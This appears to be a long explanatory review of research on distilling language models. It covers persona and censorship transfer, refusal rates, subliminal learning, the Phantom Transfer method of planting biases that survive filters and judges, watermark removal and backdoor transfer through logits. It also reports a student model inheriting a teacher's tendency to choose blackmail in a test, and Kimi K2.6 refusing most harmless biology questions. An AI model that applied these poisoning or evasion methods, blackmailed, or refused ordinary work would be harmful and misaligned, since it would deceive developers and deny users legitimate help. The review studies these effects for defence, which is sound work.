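Kimi K3 behaved safely without sounding like Claude. It lied in about 1% of its answers, whether or not testers told it that it was Claude. It used the "with you" opening about an eighth as often as Claude did, and its punctuation was like GPT-5.2's. On personality questionnaires, K3 was statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet 4.6 on seven of eight traits, but GLM matched Sonnet almost as well. Many developers now train their assistants to be polite, cautious and honest, so this resemblance is weak evidence that one copied another.

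The testers concluded that K3 has no separate Claude persona, and that any Claude text in its training had blended into its ordinary character. The phrase counts support this, because K3 could have become much more like Claude on that measure and didn't. The deception test adds little, since a rate of 1% can hardly fall. However, K3 accepted the name Claude in only five of ten runs when told to use it, so the instruction may not have worked well.

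Whether a model called itself Claude was a poor guide to what else it had learned. GLM could adopt a Claude-like manner when asked, even though it never called itself Claude in ten runs without a system prompt. K3 sometimes called itself Claude without being asked to, but it had no such manner to adopt.

### A Claude that takes Beijing's side

Training a model until it calls itself Claude doesn't necessarily change its political answers either. Fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 4's everyday answers led Qwen3.5-397B to call itself Claude 40.3% of the time. The same researchers then asked it 20 questions on sensitive Chinese topics, sampled five answers to each, and had a judge mark whether each answer asserted Beijing's position, criticised it, presented both sides or refused.

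Every fine-tuned Qwen model asserted Beijing's position significantly more often than the teachers, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which almost never did. The Qwen model trained on Claude's answers called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers about Taiwan, while Claude itself called Taiwan's status "complex and contested".

The test was small, and Qwen was trained for one pass on answers to everyday questions. If those answers didn't mention Taiwan, Qwen could have adopted Claude's position on it only by taking on more of Claude's persona, which it evidently didn't do. Calling Qwen3-235B Claude didn't change its censorship either, so Alibaba may have trained these positions into its models firmly enough that they persist whatever the model is called. A model with looser censorship, like GLM, might have given a different result.

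DeepSeek's own students provide a larger test in the other direction. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that DeepSeek-R1 censored but that three American models didn't treat as unsafe. The six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored their answers to only 0.15% to 0.30% of these questions, or about 15 to 30 answers per model. Most of the censored answers concerned Tiananmen. In one, the student introduced itself by its teacher's name, DeepSeek-R1, and then refused to answer.

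Those students probably censored so little because DeepSeek's training examples were mostly about other things. The researchers tested this by adding censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuning a small Qwen model on the result. With 30 added answers, the model censored 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, it censored 82%, or 98.5% when all ten used the same refusal sentence. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell, but it also censored more questions on other Chinese topics.

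So censorship passes easily from teacher to student when the training data contain examples of it, even if they are only 3% of the total. It hardly passes at all through answers about other subjects. Qwen, by contrast, picked up the name from answers that never mentioned it.

A developer can also have a teacher model write answers it wouldn't normally give. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those topics. If so, some of DeepSeek's political caution comes from text that Claude wrote.

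### Whether distilled models lose the teacher's safeguards

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are dangerous because they are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. A competitor could get Claude's skill at programming or biology without the training that makes Claude refuse to help with a bioweapon. Michael Kratsios, the presidential science adviser, made a stronger claim in the White House memorandum of April 2026. He wrote that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

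A model trained on another model's answers can lack the original's safeguards even if nobody deliberately removes them. A developer who wants Claude's programming skill sends it programming tasks, so few of the answers are refusals. Any refusals are useless as programming examples, and the developer can delete them with a simple search, as volunteers did with ShareGPT.

Some of the teacher's safeguards are separate filters that companies run to block a request or a reply, and a student can't learn from an answer the teacher never wrote. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Weidener, Brkić and colleagues sent models 15 requests for harmful biological work that any well-behaved model should refuse. The four Claude models refused every time, but every refusal came from a filter.

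Distillation can also weaken refusals that the student already had. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used a public set of harmless instructions to distill larger instruction-tuned models into smaller ones from the same families. They then tested the students on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. A small Llama model complied with 40% of the requests, up from 12% before distillation, although its teacher was an ordinary Llama assistant and nobody had tried to remove any safeguards.

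A Qwen student went from 18% to 31%, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset, with no teacher, produced 32%, so the teacher wasn't the whole cause. The format of the examples also mattered. Without the special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, the distilled Qwen model stayed at 18%, though the Llama model still rose to 30%. Further training of almost any kind can weaken a model's refusals, so a developer who distils another model should expect to repeat the safety training afterwards.

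### What Chinese models refuse

Whether a released model refuses harmful requests therefore depends a lot on what its own developer did after distillation. Weidener and colleagues' test shows how much the results vary. They sent each of the 15 requests five times:

| Model | Developer | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 100% |
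| GLM-5 | Zhipu | 73% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | 72% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | Alibaba | 48% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 1% |

American agencies accuse all the Chinese companies in the table of distillation, and those companies' models have refusal rates ranging from 1% to 100%. OpenAI's small model refused less often than five of the six Chinese models. If distillation reliably removed safeguards, Moonshot's model shouldn't have the highest refusal rate.

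Kimi K2.6's 100% refusal rate on the 15 harmful requests is less impressive than it looks, though. The model also refused about 95% of the questions in the benchmark's main set. A third of those questions concerned harmless human proteins, so it must have refused most of the harmless ones too. Weidener and colleagues also counted empty and filtered replies to the 15 harmful requests as refusals, so some of those refusals may have come from the company that hosted the model.

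Government test results are similarly mixed. In 2025, NIST, the American standards agency, used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals) on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528. The model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the AI testing centre within NIST, reported better results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, with or without a jailbreak, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

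Reports about GLM-5.2 seem to conflict, probably because the tasks were worded differently. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the non-profit SaferAI found no refusals on its hacking and biology tasks. A model can refuse someone who announces a crime and still help with the same technical work when the request sounds professional.

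Kimi K3 did no better on such work. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or attacks on a simulated network.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of distillation. In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters and left the American companies' filters on. This fairly compares what the public can use, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models' training. To measure distillation's effect, someone would need to train the same student with and without Claude's answers, give both versions the same safety training, and compare their refusals. None of the accused companies has published such a test.

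The teacher's safeguards may also leave the student without a skill. K3 never gained full control of the target program in the institutes' 41 exploit tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset collected from Claude would contain few answers for K3 to learn from. That is a reasonable guess, but K3 may simply be a weaker model. If The Decoder is right, Anthropic's filters protected against one dangerous ability even after Claude's outputs had left Anthropic's control.

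### Values that pass without refusals

A refusal test can miss a trait that passes from teacher to student. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to make opposite choices in 22 short scenarios, so that one became more willing to accept a risk of harm to people and the other less willing. Both versions then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. The resulting data contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

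They fine-tuned small models from Alibaba, Mistral and IBM on each set of answers. Then they tested the students on ManagerBench, where a model managing some operation must choose between reaching its goal and avoiding a stated risk of human harm. The table shows how often two of the students avoided the harm:

| Student | Taught by the harm-accepting version | Taught by the harm-avoiding version |
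|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 59% |
| Granite-4.1-8B (IBM) | 28% | 52% |

The Mistral student shifted in the same direction. The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with a Mistral teacher, and the Granite student hardly shifted, so a teacher's attitude doesn't pass equally well to every student.

On two benchmarks of harmful requests, including HarmBench, the students' refusals showed no consistent pattern. But the two Qwen teachers' refusals didn't differ significantly from the original model's, so the students had little difference to inherit. The experiment does show that a teacher can look normal on a refusal benchmark and still pass on a greater willingness to let people come to harm. Checking that the teacher's answers were correct wouldn't have revealed the problem either.

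Later safety training helped only partly. Tang and Yen trained students of the harm-accepting teacher and students of the unmodified one on pairs of better and worse answers. All of them became more likely to avoid harm, but the gap between the two groups shrank only from 15 to 13 percentage points for Qwen, and from 17 to 7 for Granite. Fine-tuning on examples of safe answers alone made the students less likely to avoid harm, and all four did so less than 8% of the time.

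## Hidden biases that pass through ordinary-looking text

Tang and Yen's student models picked up a tolerance for harm from correct answers to science questions. Those answers were still sentences, so the teacher model's wording might have carried traces of that tolerance. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues left almost no room for such traces by training students only on lists of numbers, and the students still picked up their teacher's favourite animal. A trait passed on this way shows up in ordinary conversation without a trigger, but nobody could find it by reading the training data.

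### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

The teacher and student started as copies of the same model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers gave the teacher a system prompt saying that it loved owls. They then gave it a few random numbers, asked it to continue the sequence, and threw away every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They fine-tuned the student, which never received the owl prompt, on the remaining lists. Finally, they asked the student many times, in different phrasings, to name its favourite animal.

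Student models named their teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students whose teacher had no favourite named that animal or tree 12% of the time. Preferences also passed through computer code. Students of a model that gave harmful answers gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

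The signal must lie in which numbers the teacher picks. Schrodi and colleagues later traced it to a small set of positions in the lists, where teachers with different preferences would have picked different numbers. Hiding those positions from the student during training mostly removed the effect.

Cloud and colleagues also found that a teacher's numbers had little effect on a student built on a different base model, which matters a great deal when the two models come from different companies. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which could pass preferences to each other and reportedly started from the same parameters.

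### Why the starting point matters

A toy model with two parameters, u and v, illustrates the idea. Suppose it answers number questions with u + v, and its liking for owls is u + 2v. Both parameters start at 1, so its number answer is 2 and its liking for owls is 3. The teacher is a copy with v raised to 2, which increases its liking for owls to 5 and, as a side effect, its number answer to 3.

The student starts from the original and trains only to answer 3. Training raises both parameters equally, because they contribute equally to the number, and stops when each reaches 1.5. The student's liking for owls is now 4.5, although its training never involved owls. Suppose a student from another developer has the same number rule, but its liking for owls is u − 2v. The same training moves its liking from −1 to −1.5, so it likes owls slightly less than before.

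Cloud and colleagues proved a general version. Write Δ for the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and J for the matrix that records how much each parameter affects the outputs on the training questions. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. A small training step towards those outputs moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

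Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the training questions are about. The argument only works if J and Δ refer to the same parameters in the same starting state. It also covers only a very small step, and it doesn't tell you how strong the effect will be after real training.

An owl prompt changes no parameters, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to a teacher made with one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) helps close this gap. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations. They measured the vector by averaging the difference between the activations with and without the prompt. When they removed the vector from the teacher but left the prompt in place, the numbers the teacher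 generated no longer passed on the preference. Students trained on ordinary teacher data developed a closely aligned vector, and cancelling it removed more than half of the trait.

The vectors also explain some failures. In one Qwen model, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs couldn't make the model prefer those animals, and students didn't learn those preferences either.

A steering vector that makes Qwen favor a particular animal also changes which numbers it generates, in ways specific to Qwen. When Blank and colleagues steered an OLMo model with its own vectors for the same traits, it got worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Training an OLMo student on those numbers therefore should not push it towards the trait.

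### When two developers share a base

Claude, GPT and Kimi come from companies that pretrain their own base models. If subliminal learning were the only way for hidden preferences to pass between models, these companies' models would be unlikely to pick them up from one another.

But many developers fine-tune an open base model from Alibaba or Meta instead of pretraining their own, and so do the developers of the models they use as teachers. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the s1 model and the largest of DeepSeek's Qwen students all descend from the same Qwen2.5 base. A start-up that fine-tunes that base on answers from any of them has a student and teacher with a shared base, perhaps without having thought about it. So does a company that distils its own large model into later versions built on the same base. With closed models, outsiders often can't tell whether the teacher and student share a base,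 because companies rarely disclose this about their products.

Models don't always need to share a base model for this to happen. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) passed a preference between different base models through numbers in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, although the effect was weak.

### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was mostly an accident of fine-tuning with LoRA. LoRA trains a small addition to each weight matrix. This addition is the product of two thin matrices, and their shared dimension, the rank, sets how much it can express. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000. Cloud and colleagues had fine-tuned their open models at rank 8. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes GPT-4.1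 for customers.

Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment on a Qwen model at many ranks, using 10,000 examples each time. The original model named cats in 9.5% of its answers. Students of a cat-loving teacher did so in 11% at rank 2, 39% at rank 8, 12% at rank 32 and about 1% at rank 128. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues had also seen subliminal learning only under low-rank training. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that AI agents doing open-ended research found the same rise and fall with rank.

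Taken alone, those results would have meant that large developers could mostly ignore the problem by fine-tuning all their parameters. In November, Feng and colleagues replied that Nief's group had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) at every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer of the preference declined steadily from rank 1 upwards instead of rising and then falling. After training on 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%.

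When they increased the data to 500,000 different examples, students at every rank they tested picked up the preference strongly, as did fully fine-tuned students. Repeating a small dataset did not work as well as adding new examples. After 40 passes over 10,000 examples, high-rank students preferred cats less than students that had seen 25,800 examples twice.

Their explanation is that a student can imitate the numbers either by memorising individual lists or by making one simple change, such as becoming slightly more cat-loving, that makes all the lists more likely. A low rank limits how much the student can memorise, and a huge dataset gives it more to memorise, so both push it towards the simple change. Penalties that kept the student close to its original parameters also strengthened the effect. This is awkward for developers, who use such penalties to prevent unwanted side effects of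 fine-tuning.

I find this reply convincing on the narrow point. LoRA isn't necessary.

The 87% figure is close to a best case, though, because the researchers reported each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest effect, and a real developer would choose the rate for other reasons. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that the demonstrations also usually need tens of thousands of examples from a single biased teacher.

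Nief also objected that the inherited preference depends on the system prompt, and that objection still stands. The Qwen students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which gives the model's name and maker. The rank-8 student named cats 39% of the time with that prompt, 2.6% without it, and 1% with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default prompt they had used in training, so their results don't address this. A company that deploys a student under a new system prompt might switch off an inherited preference without knowing it was there.

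### From emerald to green

A student may inherit a different bias from the one its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals and measured how much each of the 30 possible answers gained in the student. When the teacher's favourite was emerald, the student's probability of answering "green" could rise by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 combinations of teacher and training setup (75%), some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. In 508 of the 900, at least one of the answers that gained more came from the same group as the favourite, such as the same colour family or region.

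These gains are relative to the original model, so an answer can still be unlikely after a large gain. But a tester who checks only for the exact trait could miss most of what changed. In all of these experiments, the teacher and student started from the same base model, so it isn't clear whether traits drift in the same way between models from different companies.

A student model sometimes picks up the subject of its teacher's preference but not whether the teacher liked or disliked it. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teacher did so in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. With colours, the attitude did carry over. Students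 of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite in 65% of answers, compared with only 3% for students of a teacher that hated it. An attempt to plant a dislike through numbers could therefore produce a fondness instead, as it did with cats.

### Phantom Transfer

Few developers train on lists of random numbers or share a base model with their rivals. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the method in *Phantom Transfer* to get around both limits. Their teachers, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered the 52,000 everyday instructions in the Alpaca dataset. A system prompt told the teacher to feel positively about one target: Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. Each request also asked for a short answer, which left the teacher little room to express that feeling.

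The researchers then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns for the target, such as "Parliament" or "sterling" for the United Kingdom. GPT-5.1-mini, given the target and a description of the attack, rated each remaining answer three times for positive feeling towards the target. The researchers dropped any answer that received a rating above zero. The answers that passed both filters looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. One explains an API as "A software intermediary."

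They fine-tuned four students on this data, including GPT-4.1 and OLMo 2, and asked each one 50 variants of "Name your favourite…". Students trained on data from a teacher without the prompt almost never named the target. Those trained on the biased data often did, even when the teacher was Gemma and the student GPT-4.1. Three further students also picked up preferences from Gemma's answers, but very unevenly:

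| Student | Named Reagan | Named Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% |

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that work on the training data, although one of these was a control that deleted a random tenth of it. Others removed answers with unusual word counts, looked for clusters in numerical representations of the text, or had another model paraphrase every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on Gemma's answers:

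| Target | Random tenth deleted | Filtered by a judge that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The judge did badly, but the comparison is a little unfair because the researchers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to remove whatever it could recognise when they built the dataset. It was unlikely to find much more on another pass. Paraphrasing did better than the paper's summary suggests, cutting the Stalin result from 33% to 8% and, for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the Reagan result from 78% to 24%. But no defence worked consistently. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrasing is also unreliable against subliminal learning between models that share a base.

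The attack's strength depended more on the biased answers' share of the data than on their number. Mixing 2,000 biased answers with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. Answers to open-ended requests such as "tell me a story" also passed on the preference much better than answers to narrow ones.

### How the preference gets across

If GPT-4.1 can pick up Gemma's preference, the signal can't depend on shared parameters. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models pretrained on similar text learn similar associations, so that all of them link certain words and framings to the same target. Some of the answers the judge caught show what this could look like. The pro-British teacher listed "Bin liners" among the things people forget for a party, and consoled someone whose pet had died with "Oh, love, how dreadful."

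Further investigation supports this account. Feng and colleagues report that the filtered data still contain faint traces of the preference, which people and language models can often identify by reading the data. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an earlier post about the attack, describes a student model that trained on pro-Stalin data and became pro-Lenin, a near miss you'd expect if the data pointed to a general area of meaning.

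So Phantom Transfer is probably closer to the experiment in which students learned Claude's name from its style than to the one with owls and numbers. The student already associates a manner of writing with a subject, and training makes it write in that manner. One result doesn't fit this explanation neatly. When the researchers produced the preference with a steering vector and did no filtering, students mostly learned less from the answers, even though the answers praised the target openly. Draganov and colleagues call this confusing, and it suggests that we still don't know which features of the text cause the transfer.

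The difference matters for defence because a good enough reader could in principle catch a signal made of faint meanings, whoever built the student. If the signal exists only in the parameters of one base model, it might be invisible to any reader, but it mostly affects students that share that base.

### Teachers' habits that survive filtering

Models can also pass on biases that nobody planted. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 answer 20,000 ordinary requests. Gemma 3 tends to express distress when people repeatedly tell it that it is wrong. Conmy removed every exchange with even slight negative emotion and fine-tuned a Qwen base model on the rest. The resulting model still expressed more distress than one trained on a Llama model's answers, though its average distress score was only 0.68 on a ten-point scale.

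Perhaps the student had come to identify as Gemma and was behaving accordingly. To check, Conmy deleted all the answers that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. The new student no longer identified as Gemma but showed just as much distress, so the distress evidently didn't depend on that identity.

The same method passed on political falsehoods. Researchers trained a Llama base model on data from a small Qwen model that often denies documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen. A filter found only four China-related examples out of 20,000 and removed them. The student denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 1% before training. This is hard to reconcile with the results for the models DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, which censored fewer than 0.3% of their answers. However, one test counted false denials and the other counted censored answers, and the students were different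 too. Conmy mentions later work suggesting that general political content may have carried the trait. Until someone runs both tests on the same students, it is safer to say that censorship sometimes passes through answers on other subjects.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a similar problem inside a company. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training on example answers.) The team fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 requests, with answers from different teacher models. Answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which started from different parameters than Flash, passed on a habit of doubting that the year is 2026 and a tendency to choose blackmail in a contrived test. Answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 did not pass on these habits, and the student's scores roughly followed its teacher's.

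Deleting the most relevant requests had almost no effect, but the habits disappeared when the team kept those requests and replaced Gemini's answers with another teacher's. When the requests are deleted, the student seems to infer how to respond to them from its teacher's other answers, whereas replacement answers teach it to respond differently. Conmy found the same pattern with blackmail in an Nvidia student taught by Gemma 4. Deleting the role-play requests left the blackmail rate at 26%, while replacing their answers lowered it to 9%.

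### Watermarks as deliberate tracers

A teacher model's developer can also add a harmless statistical pattern to the model's outputs to find out later who trained on them. In a common type of text watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, the developer uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and the rest, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before the model picks one. The list changes at every position, so readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

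A student that trains on this text learns that certain words follow certain others a little too often. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues called the effect radioactivity in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). To test for it, the key's owner takes N tokens predicted by the suspected student, counts the number S that are green, and computes

z = (S − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ)),

where γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Suppose γ is 25% and the student picks green tokens 26.5% of the time. No reader would notice 1.5 extra points. But over 10,000 tokens z is about 3.5, which chance alone would reach about once in 4,000 tests. Over 40,000 tokens z is about 6.9, and chance is no longer a serious explanation. The tester has to count repeated phrases only once, because repetitions aren't independent evidence.

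With access to the student's weights, Sander and colleagues could detect watermarked text that made up only 5% of the fine-tuning data, with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000. The student didn't need to share the teacher's base model, because the watermark is a pattern in the visible words that any model can learn.

A watermark in the student's output is much better evidence than a name or a writing style. The key is random, so the student can't have learned the same pattern from the web by accident, and the tester can calculate the false alarm rate in advance. The watermark still doesn't show that the student's developer queried the teacher directly, since the text could have come from a public dataset. The test also works only if the teacher's developer watermarked the text beforehand, and that developer has to run the test itself unless it shares the key. Google said in 2024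 that it watermarks text from its Gemini app. Anthropic's public accusations, by contrast, rest on account records.

A student model's developer can remove a watermark inherited from the teacher. Pan, Liu and colleagues, in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), inferred a watermark's rules from the teacher's text. They could then remove the pattern by rewriting the training data or by cancelling the bias whenever the student generated text. The absence of a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on another model's text.

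### Outputs altered to hinder students

Some developers change their models' outputs to make them less useful for training. The best-documented method is to withhold information, as Anthropic does with Claude's reasoning. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was developing further safeguards, but didn't explain how they would work.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to change how a teacher model picks its tokens, favouring those that would damage a student trained on them. In tests on mathematics, students learned less from these answers than from ordinarily sampled ones of similar accuracy. However, the teacher's own accuracy falls as the changes get stronger, and honest customers receive these altered answers too.

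### How far one developer can steer another's model

A bias like the one in Phantom Transfer would take less work to plant, since it needs only a system prompt. A company that has linked certain accounts to a rival could leave them open and add the prompt only to requests from those accounts. Its other customers would see nothing unusual. If the rival used those answers for most of its fine-tuning, its model might come to favour a politician, a country or perhaps a product, and the rival's filters would probably not catch the cause.

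The rival could still weaken the bias by mixing in answers from other teachers, because its strength depends on the share of biased answers. A preference without a trigger is also easy to notice once somebody asks about the right subject. When Draganov and colleagues questioned their student models directly, a judge found something off in every test of the models with the untriggered bias, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model.

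The company planting the bias also couldn't fully predict its effect. The same pro-Reagan answers produced a preference in 96% of one student model's replies and 6% of another's, and the company usually couldn't test the answers on a rival's unreleased base model first.

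## Whether a backdoor passes from teacher to student

A backdoor is harder to find than a quirk but also harder to pass on, because the teacher shows the planted behaviour only when a prompt contains the trigger. If none of the developer's prompts contain it, the student could pick up the backdoor only from traces in the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts. Whether it does depends heavily on how much of the teacher's output the developer can collect.

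### Text compared with probabilities

The most direct comparison is by Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They fine-tuned two teachers, a Qwen model and a Gemma model, to refuse whenever a prompt contained a trigger, using about 1,000 examples, half of them poisoned. They tried four triggers: the invented word "BadMagic", the numbers 86465 and 19152, and a set of common English words. With the common-word trigger, the Qwen teacher refused 99% of the time and the Gemma teacher 100%.

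Each teacher then taught two students, one of its own size and one smaller model from the same family. The students trained either on 3,000 of the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions or on 3,000 lists of numbers that it had written. For each dataset, one version of the student trained on the text alone and another learned to match the teacher's probabilities for its 1,000 likeliest tokens at every position. None of the training data demonstrated the backdoor. The table shows how often the students refused when the common-word trigger was present:

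| Student | Before training | Text, number lists | Text, instructions | Logits, number lists | Logits, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 0.5% | 3% | 9% | 69% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.5% | 19% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 2% | 1.5% | 2% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 2% | 0% | 2.5% | 56.5% |
| Average | 0.75% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 5% | 57.5% |

Training students on text alone passed on essentially none of the backdoor. Across all four triggers, these students refused 1.7% of triggered prompts, slightly less than the untrained models' 2.2%. Logit distillation on ordinary instructions passed on much of the backdoor, although the amount varied a lot between students.

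An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the teacher begins an answer with "I'm sorry" 0.01% of the time on most prompts, but 0.5% of the time when the prompt contains just one word of the trigger. If 300 of the 3,000 prompts contain such a word, a student that trains on the teacher's text will see one or two refusals, too few to teach it much. A student that trains on the teacher's probabilities will see the 0.5% figure on all 300 prompts.

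The three rare triggers passed less well, averaging about 22% with logits and ordinary instructions. But on number lists, the numeric triggers passed better than the common words. After logit distillation on those lists, the Gemma-4B student refused 35% of prompts containing 86465, compared with 2% for the common words. Ordinary instructions still worked better for 86465, at 44%.

The students refused in their own words. Mansurov and colleagues searched the students' answers for the teacher's exact sentence and never found it, even in the answers of the student that refused 85.5% of the time. The refusal rates come from a language model that judged whether each answer was a refusal, and its judgments matched human labels on 98% of a sample of 50. Some students made up reasons for refusing. Asked for a "valid SQL BadMagic query", one replied that BadMagic isn't valid SQL. A developer who read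 that answer would probably think the model was being careful.

Training on text alone may have had an effect too small to change the students' behaviour. On triggered prompts, the Gemma-4B student's typical probability for each token of the planted sentence rose from about 4% to 25% after training on instruction text, and to 56% with logits. But the researchers didn't train a comparison student on a clean teacher's answers for this part of the study, so any fine-tuning on these instructions might have raised the probability.

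The models are very small by current standards, most of the results come from a single training run, and 3,000 examples is a tiny dataset. The difference between 1.1% and 57.5% is large enough to be convincing despite these limitations. It's less clear that text would still fail to pass on the backdoor if the dataset were a thousand times larger.

### Benchmark knowledge in lists of numbers

Teachers made in the same way did seem to pass on another hidden property through text. Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models on questions from two science benchmarks, then used them to teach students through the same kinds of data, which contained no benchmark questions.

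On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the students' average score rose from 26.3% to 29.4% after training on number lists and to 31.1% after training on ordinary answers. The test has only 198 questions, so the average gain from number lists is about six more right answers, and chance could easily move a single score that much. A control weakens the number-list result further, because the smallest Qwen student gained four right answers from the number lists of a teacher that hadn't trained on GPQA, compared with seven from those of the GPQA-trained teacher.

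The evidence from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, is firmer. The same student's score rose from 50.0% to 56.3% after training on the ARC-trained teacher's number lists, and fell to 47.4% after training on the clean teacher's. ARC has more than 1,000 test questions, so chance in which questions were included can't explain a gap of almost nine points, though a second training run might give a different gap. The Gemma students' scores hardly changed. One already scored 89% and had little room to improve, but the other started at 78%, well below its teacher's 89%, and gained only 0.2 points from the number lists.

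Some of what the students picked up from the teachers may not be knowledge of science. The teachers had trained to answer with a single letter, and the test compared the probabilities of the answers, so a student could have gained by getting better at the format. Still, the teachers passed something on through text that looked unrelated to the benchmark. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that benchmark training slightly changes a model's output on almost every input, while a backdoor barely changes it unless the trigger is present.

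### Millions of examples from a shared base

A backdoor can also pass to a student through text when none of the prompts contain the trigger, if there is enough data and the student starts as a copy of the model the teacher was fine-tuned from. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen teacher to answer in French when the prompt gave a woman's name and in English otherwise. The students trained only on the teacher's number lists, as in experiments on subliminal learning.

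Three students trained on about 90,000 lists and the teacher's probabilities answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with women's names (15%, 17% and 39% individually) and 0% of the others. A student trained on the text alone, with 4.5 million lists, first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate on prompts with women's names peaked at 17% and ended at 8.5%, and its rate on the others was also 0%.

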